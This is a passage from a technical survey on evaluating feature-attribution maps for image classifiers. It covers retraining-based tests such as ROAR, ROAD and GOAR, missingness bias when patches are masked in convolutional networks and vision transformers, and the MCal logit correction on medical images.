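
Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 masks alone, as black-and-white images with no photographic content. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a classifier trained on the full photographs. The masks for the test images come from the original classifier, which saw the whole photographs, so their shapes can reveal its predictions. A small network could also identify almost perfectly which pixels of an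 altered photograph had been filled with a constant value. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, had found a related problem in methods that train one network to select pixels and another to classify from them, because the selection could encode the prediction.

Rong and colleagues address this problem by filling the gaps so that they are hard to see. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four direct neighbours 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, these averages form a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. They then add a little random noise, so that a network can't recognise filled pixels by their exact relation to their neighbours.

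They tested this noisy linear imputation by ranking eight attribution methods in two ways, removing either the most or the least important pixels first. With retraining, the rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 for a constant fill and 0.61 for the imputation. The imputation also raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining, from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least important were.

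Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining and named their test ROAD (remove and debias). Evaluating one attribution method on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR. But agreement between rankings does not prove that they are correct. Because ROAD goes back to testing the original classifier on altered images, it also relies on the fill being close enough to a real photograph. Averaging neighbours works well for scattered pixels but produces a smooth blur in a large solid gap.

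### Blurring a map can improve its score

In information theory, the data processing inequality is the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. So blurring an attribution map without using the model or the image cannot add information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) uses this fact to test ROAR.

They first proved with a two-pixel example that a map can get a better score while losing all its information about the model. Each pixel is 0 or 1 at random, and the label is the value of the first pixel. Depending on the model, the map ranks either the first or the second pixel higher, with equal probability. A classifier retrained without the top-ranked pixel can only guess in the first case but is always right in the second, so the average accuracy is 75 per cent. Replacing every map with one that always ranks the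 first pixel higher removes all information about the models, because the map is now the same for each of them. But the pixel removed is now always the one that determines the label, so accuracy falls to 50 per cent and the ROAR score improves.

On real images, Song and colleagues applied two simple filters to maps from several methods. One was a Gaussian blur, and the other replaced each value with the highest value nearby. They made 81 comparisons with each filter across CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CUB-200 (photographs of birds).

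| Test | Better score after taking the highest nearby value | Better score after Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

These counts don't show how large the differences were, and some were small. They also don't prove that the tests are wrong, because smoothing a noisy measurement can make it more accurate without adding information.

On CUB-200, retrained accuracy was 71.0 per cent after half of the pixels were removed at random, but 28.2 per cent after one random rectangle of the same area was removed. At 90 per cent removal, the figures were 62.0 and 5.3 per cent. Neither mask contains any information about the model, but ROAR would rate the rectangle as a much better explanation.

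Smoothness alone accounted for between 82 and 95 per cent of the variation in ROAR accuracy among the unfiltered maps, depending on the dataset and the fraction removed. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* that this is because smooth maps cover an object completely, while grainy ones leave bits of it visible that the new classifier can learn from. Hooker and colleagues had also noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which clearly did best in their test, seemed to remove whole objects, so part of the two methods' advantage may have come from the shape of their masks. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth the masks are alongside any ROAR score.

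### GOAR: changing the image gradually

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to removing whole pixels. ROAR leaves each pixel intact until it removes it, so a few remaining pixels may be enough for the retrained classifier. They created artificial data with 64 values per example, centred on 1 in one class and on −1 in the other, so that almost any single value reveals the class. When they mixed increasing amounts of noise into a correct attribution map, the ROAR and ROAD results did not change.

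GOAR treats the map as a direction and subtracts it from the image in increasing amounts. The result may no longer look like a photograph, so a diffusion model adds a little noise and then removes it, which brings the result closer to ordinary images. GOAR then retrains the classifier and counts how many images the classifier has misclassified at any strength so far.

ROAR and ROAD rated all the attribution methods below random on three image datasets, including CIFAR-10, while GOAR distinguished between them. When Park and colleagues left out the diffusion step, every method fell below random again because the new classifier learned from patterns left by the subtraction. In tests on tabular data, they compared GOAR and ROAR with an interpretable model's own feature weights, and GOAR usually agreed with them much better.

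Unlike the other methods, however, GOAR tests whether a map points in a useful direction in pixel space. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad consistently scored best. Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels is reasonable if the aim is only to rank them. GOAR also depends on the quality of the diffusion model, and it still measures a retrained classifier.

### Fine-tuning one model on random masks

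Several later methods train a classifier once, on randomly masked images, and use it to evaluate every attribution map. The random masks don't depend on the class or on any map, so the classifier can't learn the class from their shapes. EVAL-X, a test by Jethani and colleagues, uses a model trained to predict the class from any subset of the input. Jain and colleagues ran a retraining test with 50 per cent masking, which the next section describes.

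Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, trained classifiers on a mixture of ordinary images and images with random pixels and small squares set to zero. They scored each importance map by the area between two curves, one for removing the least important pixels first and one for removing the most important first, with a larger area being better. On Food-101, the score for integrated gradients rose from 11.6 with ordinary training to 67.7 after training with random masks. The score for SmoothGrad-Squared, the best method with ordinary training, barely changed, from 31.2 to 31.3.

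The maps that gained most keep the sign of their scores. With the masked training, removing pixels with negative scores at first raised the output for the predicted class, as it should if those pixels count against that class, whereas with ordinary training the output fell immediately. This supports Cai and colleagues' view that ROAR undervalues signed maps.

Brocki and Chung assume that the gaps made by an attribution map are similar enough to random ones. They also explain a slightly different classifier, whose ImageNet accuracy is 74.7 per cent instead of 76.2.

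*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) limits how much the removed pixels differ between training and testing. It fine-tunes the trained model on images with up to a fixed share of their pixels removed at random. To test a map, it removes a random selection of the map's top-ranked pixels, never more than that share of the image, and measures the loss of accuracy.

To check their test, they took a map from an established method and replaced 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of it with noise, so that each version should be worse than the one before. The table shows how well several tests recovered this order when they removed important pixels first. A value of −1 means the correct order, and 1 means the exact reverse. Fidelity removes the pixels and R-Fidelity removes a random selection of them, both without retraining the model.

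| Dataset and map | Fidelity | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

ROAR ranked the noisiest Grad-CAM maps highest on both datasets. F-Fidelity did best overall, but R-Fidelity matched it in three of the four cases, so most of the improvement came from removing fewer pixels, chosen at random, rather than from fine-tuning. The check shows only that F-Fidelity can detect added noise, which is easier than ranking two different attribution methods correctly. F-Fidelity also limits the number of pixels removed but not their location, so a gap concentrated on the object may still look different from the random gaps in training.

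In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) remove only one patch at a time, so that they test the classifier on exactly the kind of altered image it was trained on. They divide each image into 16 patches and fine-tune the classifier with one random patch set to zero in half of the training images. They then remove each patch in turn and record how much the score for the correct class drops. A good attribution map should rank the 16 patches in the same order as these drops.

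Fine-tuning changed ResNet-50's probability for the correct class by 0.049 on average, compared with an average difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and another network, VGG-16. Accuracy on whole images rose slightly, from 76.1 to 76.9 per cent. With the most damaging patch removed from each image, accuracy was 41.9 per cent before fine-tuning and 54.0 per cent after. The model may have improved because it got used to blank patches or because it learned to rely on other parts of the image, and it isn't possible to tell which from the accuracy figures.

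The choice of fill had little effect in this test. Rankings with a zero fill correlated at 0.99 with those for random noise and 0.96 with those for blur. Skipping the fine-tuning changed the ranking more, with a correlation of 0.89. Of the 23 attribution methods, the best that works with any model scored only 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. BagNet-33, a network designed to be explainable, scored 0.80.

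Hesse and colleagues still assume that the fine-tuned model relies on the same features as the original. They remove only one patch at a time, so their test can miss redundant regions, as the sliding square does.

Cai and colleagues stay closer to the original model by fine-tuning only its last layer on images that keep the highest-ranked pixels and have the rest removed. The model can then use only features that it already extracts. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, this was about 100 times faster than full retraining. But the masks still come from the attribution maps, so their shape can reveal the class.

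### What the data contain and what the model uses

Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration with artificial data shows why a retrained model can't stand in for the original. Each example consists of 16 numbers:

`x = a*z/10 + d*η + ε/10`

The label indicates whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of a are non-zero, so only the first four numbers contain z. The disturbance η affects all 16 numbers, in proportions set by d, and ε is independent noise. Hooker and colleagues ranked the twelve numbers without z as the most important, which they considered the worst possible ranking. When they removed these numbers from a fitted linear model, its accuracy soon fell. When they refitted the model after each removal, its accuracy stayed the same until all twelve were removed. They took this as evidence that retraining exposes a bad ranking.

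But the original model did use those twelve numbers. For almost any choice of a and d, its least-squares fit gives all twelve non-zero weights, because they help the model estimate the disturbance η and subtract it from the four numbers that contain z. Without them, the original model no longer cancels the disturbance and makes mistakes, whereas a refitted model can cancel it using the remaining four numbers. Retraining therefore shows that the twelve numbers are not needed to learn the task, but it does not show that the original model depended on them.

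In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) draw the same distinction for Shapley values. They argue that the right choice depends on the application, and find that one works better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery.

ROAR measures how well a new model can learn the task without the removed pixels, which is a property of the data. It can give the wrong result for an existing model, such as the earlier classifier that recognises huskies only by the snow. Suppose an attribution map correctly marks the snow. ROAR removes the snow from every image and trains a new classifier, which can learn to recognise the dogs themselves. Accuracy may hardly change, so the correct map would get a poor score.

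## How blacked-out patches change a classifier's predictions

Retraining tests replace the model under study with a new one. Jain and colleagues instead kept the original classifiers and recorded how their predictions changed as more of each image was removed. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, with ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million. They trained both on ImageNet, altering the images only by random cropping and flipping, so neither network had learned from images with artificial gaps.

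The test used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Removing a square meant painting it black for ResNet-50 and leaving out the matching patch token for ViT-S. Squares were removed in random order, from most to least salient, and from least to most salient, with the same order for both networks. The salience scores came from an attribution map of a standard ResNet-50, which is only a rough guide to relevance.

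One example is a photograph of a flatworm with some squares blacked out. ResNet-50 changed its prediction to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black. ViT-S either kept "flatworm" or switched to "sea slug", which looks similar. The label "crossword puzzle" describes the scattered black squares rather than the photograph.

### A skew towards mazes and crosswords

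When half of each image was covered with black squares, ResNet-50 assigned a large share of the photographs to a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Agarwal and Nguyen had found a similar skew when they greyed out superpixels.

Jain and colleagues measured the skew with the entropy of the predicted classes. If p1, p2 and so on are the shares of images that the classifier assigns to each class, then:

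`entropy = -(p1*ln(p1) + p2*ln(p2) + ...)`

With 1,000 classes, the entropy of the predicted labels ranges from 0, if every image gets the same label, to ln 1000 ≈ 6.9, if all classes are predicted equally often. It fell steeply for ResNet-50 as more squares were blacked out, but stayed high for ViT-S with dropped tokens.

A more general measure compares the class shares before and after masking. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, define missingness bias as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

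`bias = q1*ln(q1/p1) + q2*ln(q2/p2) + ...`

Here p is a class's share of the predictions on the original images and q is its share on the masked ones. Suppose a classifier labels half of a set of photographs "cat" and half "dog", and after masking it labels 80 per cent "cat" and 20 per cent "dog". The bias is:

`0.8*ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2*ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193`

The unit is the nat, because the logarithms are natural. The entropy in this example falls from 0.693 to 0.500, also a difference of 0.193. The drop in entropy and the KL divergence are always equal when the original shares are equal, as they roughly are on ImageNet. On an unbalanced dataset they can differ a lot. If the shares change from 80/20 to 20/80, the entropy stays the same but the KL divergence is 0.83.

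The formula uses only the total number of predictions for each class, so errors that cancel across classes don't affect it. Suppose there are 100 cats and 100 dogs, and after masking the classifier calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat. Its accuracy is zero, but each class still gets half of the predictions, so the bias is also zero.

The formula can also give a positive value when the fill has done no harm. Suppose half of a set of brain scans show a tumour, the mask covers the whole tumour in 60 per cent of those, and the classifier reasonably labels a scan "healthy" whenever no tumour is visible. It labels 20 per cent of the scans "tumour" and 80 per cent "healthy", which again gives 0.193, although the entire shift comes from lost information. This objection is weaker against the ImageNet result, because hiding parts of a flatworm gives no evidence that the image shows a maze.

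### Predictions change even when unimportant squares go first

Jain and colleagues also counted how often the prediction for an image stayed the same, since class shares don't measure this. ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly, even when the least salient squares were blacked out first. ViT-S kept most of its predictions until large parts of the image were gone. They attribute ResNet-50's early changes mainly to the masking, since the least salient squares should have contained little useful information. However, the salience map could be wrong about that, and a classifier may use background that the map rates low.

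They then checked how closely the new predictions were related to the original ones, using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific. Two breeds of dog are close together, while a dog and a crossword puzzle are far apart. By the time a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new predictions had little connection with its original ones. When ViT-S changed its prediction, the new class was usually still related to the old one.

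Balasubramanian and Feizi repeated these measurements on ResNet-50. The table gives the area under each curve, plotted against the share of the image blacked out, so a higher figure means less disturbance. Their salience scores came from a separate dataset of attribution maps, and their WordNet score compares each prediction with the correct label. They also tested superpixels.

| Regions and order of removal | Unchanged predictions | WordNet similarity | Class entropy |
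|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, random | 0.193 | 0.571 | 2.57 |
| Squares, most salient first | 0.359 | 0.672 | 4.57 |
| Squares, least salient first | 0.608 | 0.802 | 5.41 |
| Superpixels, random | 0.362 | 0.669 | 4.82 |
| Superpixels, most salient first | 0.213 | 0.591 | 3.98 |
| Superpixels, least salient first | 0.699 | 0.838 | 5.66 |

When the image was divided into squares, removing random squares hurt ResNet-50's predictions more than removing the most salient ones first. If the harm came mainly from lost information, removing the most salient squares first should hurt more, as it does with superpixels. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that the most salient squares tend to be adjacent and merge into one black area, while random squares form a maze-like pattern. The result with squares is probably the clearest evidence that ResNet-50 was responding to the mask.

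Jain and colleagues got similar results when they filled the squares with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image, or a random colour for every pixel instead of black. Blurring the squares caused less bias, but the researchers could still roughly make out the class of a completely blurred photograph. The bias was also weaker for very large squares, up to 56 pixels wide. It appeared in every other convolutional network they tried, including VGG-16, Inception-v3 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes to the image.

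The colour of the fill can also favour a particular class. When Balasubramanian and Feizi covered prairie grouse with black, ResNet-50 often predicted "black grouse". The black shape led the network to predict a different bird, so the drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that the network can't recognise the prairie grouse's habitat.

In a test closer to practical use, Jain and colleagues trained both kinds of network to list the objects in a photograph and then removed the people from 21,634 pictures. They kept any part of a person that overlapped another labelled object. ResNet-50's list of the remaining objects changed more than ViT-S's did. Some change is legitimate, because a tie or a surfboard is more likely when a person is present.

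### Training with half of the squares missing

If the black squares cause errors because they are unfamiliar, training on them should reduce those errors. Jain and colleagues retrained both networks on images with a random half of the squares removed, painting them black for ResNet-50 and dropping their tokens for ViT-S.

The new ResNet-50 kept its predictions far longer than the old one as squares disappeared. It had no more pixels than the old network, so the missing content did not have to change predictions as quickly as it did in the old one. But the new network may also have learned to use different features, so the improvement doesn't measure exactly how much of the original damage the fill caused.

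ViT-S behaved much the same with and without the masked training. Jain and colleagues conclude that experimenters can drop tokens from an ordinary vision transformer without retraining it. However, *PatchDropout* (2022) reports that vision transformers trained with randomly dropped tokens were more robust to missing information than ordinary ones in every case it tested. An ordinary transformer can therefore be fairly stable when tokens are missing and still perform worse than it would if trained with dropped tokens.

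### LIME explanations that depend on the colour of the mask

LIME fits its scores to predictions on masked images, so any bias from the mask also biases the scores. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 masked copies per image and tested the results in two ways.

The first test measured how consistent the explanations were across eight mask colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, the test compared the two lists of highest-scoring squares by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of squares on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 20 squares share 10, the similarity is 10/30 = 0.33. Two random lists of 20 from 196 squares would share about two, for a similarity of about 0.05.

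For ResNet-50, LIME explanations made with different mask colours agreed barely more than random explanations did. Using white squares instead of black would therefore give a largely different explanation of the same prediction. Some of the disagreement could be sampling noise, because LIME draws its masks at random. Comparing two runs with the same colour but different masks would show how much.

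For ViT-S with dropped tokens, the explanations always agreed, but only because the calculation uses no fill colour. Such agreement is not evidence that an explanation is correct.

The second test, much like the deletion score, removes the k highest-scoring squares and counts how many predictions stay the same. It compares four rankings for each network: its own LIME explanation, one from a network of the same design trained from a different random start, one from the other type of network, and a random ranking.

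On ResNet-50, all four rankings changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the network's own explanations did no better than random ones. On ViT-S, the network's own explanations changed the most predictions, followed by those of the second ViT-S, while the ResNet-50 and random rankings changed few. This order is expected if the explanations describe what a particular network uses.

The ResNet-50 result has two possible causes. The explanations may be poor because LIME computed them from masked images, or the test may not identify good explanations because it masks images too. After the training with missing squares, ResNet-50's own explanations came out ahead, but that training could have improved both the explanations and the test.

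Balasubramanian and Feizi filled the top 20 squares with grey and measured ResNet-50's accuracy. It was 70 per cent when the LIME explanations were computed with black masks, and 33 per cent when they were computed with layer masking, which carries the mask through the whole network. This suggests that the explanations from black masks were poor, and that a masking test on ResNet-50 can distinguish between some explanations, at least with a grey fill and about a tenth of the image removed.

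Jain and colleagues saw the same effect with a method by Fong and Vedaldi that optimises a single mask for each image. On ResNet-50, its explanations, like LIME's, looked no better than random.

### How token dropping works

Jain and colleagues drop tokens in four steps:

1. Turn the whole image into 196 patch tokens and add their position vectors, as usual.
2. Find every token whose square overlaps the region to be removed. If the region covers only part of a square, the whole token goes.
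3. Delete those tokens from the list. Keep the class token and the other patch tokens.
4. Run the shorter list through all the layers and take the prediction from the class token.

The first step has to come before the third because numbering the squares after deleting some would give the remaining ones the wrong positions, as if someone had cut pieces out of the photograph and pushed the rest together. When images in a batch lose different numbers of tokens, the code pads the shorter lists with dummy tokens and blocks attention to them.

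Removing a square's token affects attention differently from painting the square black. For each token, an attention layer computes a positive number for every token in the input and divides each number by the total, so the resulting weights add up to 1. Suppose the numbers for four squares are 4, 3, 2 and 1, which gives weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the experimenter removes the last two tokens, the first two get weights of 4/7 ≈ 0.57 and 3/7 ≈ 0.43. The ratio between them stays the same, and the removed squares contribute nothing. If the experimenter paints the last two squares black instead, their tokens stay in the input with their position vectors, so they still receive some weight and add something to the result.

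Balasubramanian and Feizi write that dropping tokens makes a transformer insensitive to both the colour and the shape of the mask. This is certainly true of colour, because dropping tokens removes the fill. The claim about shape is less clear, because the remaining tokens keep their positions, which show where the gap is. A network that always received 196 tokens in training has also never processed a list of 98, so dropping tokens doesn't guarantee that its internal states stay within their usual range.

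*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) reports almost no difference in accuracy between dropping the tokens for black squares and processing them. The researchers used images in which only a narrow column was visible, and dropped tokens mainly to save computation. But they had fine-tuned their transformers on such images, so the networks could already have learned that black squares carry no information.

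### Architecture, training and removal method

Jain and colleagues mainly compare ResNet-50, a convolutional network given images with blacked-out patches, with ViT-S, an attention-based model from which the tokens for the masked patches are dropped. The better results for ViT-S could come from either the architecture or the masking method.

In an appendix, they partly fill this gap by also painting squares black for ViT-S. It still did much better than ResNet-50 on class entropy, unchanged predictions and WordNet similarity. Dropping the tokens instead improved the results further, but by a smaller amount. So a large part of the advantage over ResNet-50 appears without dropping tokens, and the case for dropping them rests on that smaller improvement.

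*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) tested convolutional networks and transformers on images with some square patches set to zero. With half of the patches removed at random, ResNet-50, a convolutional network, had an accuracy of 0.1 per cent, while DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, reached 70 per cent. The larger DeiT-B reached 37 per cent with nine tenths of the image removed. In DeiT-B's later layers, attention fell mostly on the visible patches.

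The transformers may have had an advantage in these tests because the black squares lined up exactly with their patches. No patch contained an edge between image and mask, whereas a convolutional network's filters cross those edges throughout the image.

Training also affects how well a model handles masked images. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that DeiT models, which learn from heavily altered images, are more robust to masking than plain vision transformers. They also tested convolutional networks whose training included alterations that leave grey areas in the image. The table shows the area under the accuracy curve as random squares are removed.

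| Network | Black squares | Grey squares |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, plain training | 0.181 | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50, training with grey areas | 0.651 | 0.723 |
| EfficientNet, training with grey areas | 0.252 | 0.661 |
| MobileNet-v3, training with grey areas | 0.272 | 0.621 |

Training ResNet-50 differently, without changing its architecture, more than tripled its score with black squares, so attention alone can't explain the gap between 0.1 and 70 per cent. For EfficientNet and MobileNet-v3, the benefit was mostly limited to squares of the colour used in training. A modern convolutional network could appear stable when tested with grey squares but give very different results with black ones.

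Jain and colleagues avoided most of this problem by training both networks with only crops and flips. Salman and colleagues controlled for it by fine-tuning both kinds of network on masked images. ViT-S was still up to 12 per cent more accurate than ResNet-50 on images reduced to a column. Attention therefore seems to help, but by much less than comparing networks that weren't trained on masked images suggests.

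### Medical images and models pretrained on masked images

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) repeats the original contrast with new examples. ResNet-50 misclassified partly masked photographs that vision transformers still classified correctly when tokens were discarded. The paper states that discarding tokens causes no missingness bias.

Sridhar and colleagues' results contradict this. They tested a larger vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on brain scans and averaged the KL divergence over different amounts of masking.

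| Treatment | Missingness bias (nats) |
|---|---|
| Black squares | 0.170 |
| Squares in the average colour | 0.097 |
| Blocking attention to the removed squares | 0.150 |
| Black squares, after fine-tuning on masked scans | 0.00067 |

Blocking attention to a token has the same effect on the prediction as dropping the token, yet blocking removed only about an eighth of the bias. For two equally common classes, 0.150 nats would correspond to a change from 50/50 to about 77/23. In one example, the classifier switched from "tumour" to "healthy" although the tumour was still visible.

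Some of the shift could come from patches hiding tumours, as in the earlier example. But fine-tuning nearly eliminated the shift without restoring any of the missing content, so hidden tumours don't make such a shift inevitable. Sridhar and colleagues also greatly reduced it by correcting only the classifier's outputs. They note that nobody knows how missingness bias depends on the architecture and on how varied the dataset is. Brain scans all look much alike, so a classifier trained on them may rely on seeing the whole image, which an ImageNet classifier can't do.

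Token dropping should suit a masked autoencoder (MAE) best. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) describes how an MAE learns by reconstructing images with three quarters of their patches missing. The encoder, which is later used for classification, receives only the visible quarter, with no placeholders for the missing patches. It is therefore pretrained on the same kind of shortened token list that token dropping produces, although a classifier built on it may later have been trained on whole images.

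Even so, two models that learned from masked images can react very differently to masking. *Growing to See* (2026) compared large MAE transformers pretrained in the ordinary way and by Stacking, a method that enlarges the network during training. Their accuracy on whole images differed by only 0.84 percentage points, but the gap was much larger when patches were missing. Accuracy on whole images therefore does not reliably predict how a model will behave in a masking experiment.

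*Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compared CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, with a version of CLIP trained with masking and a new model, DREAM, which also learns to generate images. With more than a fifth of the image masked, both models trained with masking beat ordinary CLIP by about 0.7 per cent. With more than four fifths masked, DREAM's accuracy was over six times CLIP's, though a small difference can produce a large ratio when both accuracies are low. DREAM may be more accurate because the mask biases its predictions less, or because it recognises objects better from fragments. Counting how often each class appears among the wrong predictions would help distinguish these explanations, because a mask that biases predictions should push them towards the same few wrong classes.

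## Repairing masked predictions without retraining the classifier

Fine-tuning on masked images reduces missingness bias, but it also changes the classifier that the researcher wanted to explain. Sridhar and colleagues leave the network's weights unchanged and correct only its outputs. They claim that missingness bias is often superficial, so a small correction can replace retraining.

The main example is a vision transformer that detects tumours in brain scans. It correctly labelled a whole scan "tumour" and gave the same answer under a mask that left some of the relevant patches visible. Blacking out irrelevant patches instead changed the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Predictions for many other scans shifted the same way, even when the mask avoided the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

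### An affine correction to the class scores

A classifier's last layer computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. MCal, the method from Sridhar and colleagues, changes the logits before this conversion:

`corrected z = W*z + b`

For m classes, z is the list of m logits, W is an m-by-m matrix of weights, and b is a list of m constants. W can rescale a class's logit or mix in the logits of other classes, and b adds a fixed amount, positive or negative, to each logit.

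In one of the paper's illustrations, a masked scan goes from 70 per cent "healthy" to 40 per cent. A 70/30 split means the "healthy" logit is ln(70/30) = 0.85 higher than the "tumour" logit. If W leaves the logits unchanged and b lowers "healthy" by 1.25, the difference becomes −0.40, which gives "healthy" a probability of 40 per cent.

The fitting has three steps:

1. Run the classifier on an unmasked image and record the predicted class.
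2. Black out random patches, run the classifier again, and record the logits.
3. Over many such pairs, adjust W and b so that the corrected logits give a high probability to the class from the first step.

The method needs no correct labels and no access to the network's weights, and each fit took at most five seconds.

If the unmasked image's predicted class is c, the loss for one pair is:

`loss = ln(e^z1 + ... + e^zm) - zc`

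Here z1 to zm are the corrected logits. They depend linearly on W and b, so the second term is linear. The first term is convex, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The loss summed over all pairs is therefore convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step that reduces the loss, can't get stuck in a worse solution, although it can when training a whole network.

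Sridhar and colleagues add that the fit always reaches the same solution, though b is not strictly unique, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Convexity guarantees the best affine map only for this loss, not for the missingness bias. They could not minimise the bias directly because it depends only on which class ranks first, so it changes in jumps and provides no gradient.

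The bias varies with the amount of masking, so the method fits a separate map for each of 16 masking rates, from 0/16 to 15/16, and applies the map for the rate closest to the image's. For example, if masking a quarter of a scan adds 0.5 to the "healthy" logit and masking three quarters adds 2, a single map that subtracts 1.25 removes 0.75 too much in the first case and 0.75 too little in the second, whereas separate maps can correct both.

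### Results on medical images

Sridhar and colleagues tested the method with the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on brain scans, chest X-rays and microscope images of breast tissue. The table shows the missingness bias in nats, averaged over the masking rates. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling are standard ways to correct a classifier's confidence. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number, while Platt scaling gives each class its own factor and constant.

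| Treatment | Brain scans | Chest X-rays | Breast tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patches, no correction | 0.118 | 0.170 | 0.187 |
| Patches in the average colour | 0.151 | 0.097 | 0.420 |
| Blocking attention to removed patches | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.116 | 0.165 | 0.186 |
| Platt scaling | 0.127 | 0.202 | 0.166 |
| Fine-tuning on masked images | 0.00067 | 0.0267 | 0.0219 |
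| MCal, separate maps | 0.00743 | 0.00882 | 0.00429 |

The values 0.170, 0.097 and 0.150, given earlier for brain scans, are the chest X-ray results. On brain scans, blocking attention made the bias slightly worse.

MCal reduced the bias by a factor of 16 on brain scans, 19 on chest X-rays and 44 on breast tissue. Fine-tuning was about 11 times better than MCal on brain scans, but MCal was better on the other two datasets, by factors of 3 and 5.

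However, the setup of this comparison favours MCal. Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned the network on images in which each patch was masked with probability 1/2. With 196 patches masked independently, about 95 per cent of training images would have between 43 and 57 per cent of their patches masked, so the network would rarely see light or heavy masking. MCal had a separate map for each masking rate. When it used a single map for all rates, it typically did worse than fine-tuning.

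Temperature scaling could not have helped, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number does not change which is largest. The small differences between its row and the first row probably come from different random masks.

### Is the bias only in the outputs?

MCal receives only the logits and the masking rate, so two scans that match on both always get the same corrected prediction. If masking had destroyed the network's information about the tumour, no correction of the logits could recover it. Accuracy is therefore a better test of the claim than the share of predictions in each class, which can look right even when individual predictions are wrong.

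On artificial data with three classes, MCal raised accuracy on masked inputs from 59 to 93 per cent. The outputs for one class had shifted towards another class but still formed a separate cluster, so an affine map could move them back. On brain scans, the corrected classifier was about as accurate as the original or more accurate at every masking rate. This is good evidence that the logits of masked scans still contain usable information, though Sridhar and colleagues report no such comparison for the other two imaging datasets. Black patches could also disturb every layer and still shift the logits consistently enough for an affine map to undo, so the correction's success doesn't show that the bias arises in the outputs.

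The fitting target is a more serious problem. If a mask covers the whole tumour, the loss still favours "tumour", because that was the prediction for the unmasked scan. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) used a similar loss to fine-tune a whole transformer, and proved that the best possible model outputs the average of the original model's predictions over all images with the same visible patches.

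In the earlier example, half of the scans show a tumour and the mask hides 60 per cent of those tumours. Out of 100 scans, 80 have no visible tumour, and 30 of those have a hidden one. The ideal model therefore gives each of the 80 a tumour probability of 30/80 = 0.375 and labels them all "healthy". If 80 of the 100 scans had tumours and the mask hid 48 of them, 68 scans would have no visible tumour, and 48 of those would have a hidden one. The ideal model would then label all 68 "tumour", purely because tumours are common in the dataset. MCal can only approximate this ideal model, since it works from the logits and uses the predicted class as its target, but its loss trains it towards the same behaviour.

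In the first case, the missingness bias is still 0.193 nats, as calculated earlier. So a correct repair doesn't have to reduce the bias to zero, and a bias near zero doesn't prove that the repair is correct.

The experiments address only part of this objection. The shift towards "healthy" persisted when the central patches stayed visible, so hidden tumours can't explain all of the original bias. But Sridhar and colleagues did not report separate results for MCal when the mask covers the tumour. A direct test would be to cover exactly the tumour and check whether the corrected probability of "tumour" falls.

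The size of each map also depends on the number of classes. The brain-scan task has four classes, so each map has only 4 × 4 + 4 = 20 parameters. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a map would have 1,001,000 parameters and need far more data. Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting when there are many classes, but they did not test MCal on ImageNet, the source of the best-known examples of missingness bias. Their text experiments don't test this case either, because they used multiple-choice questions.

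### Explaining the corrected classifier

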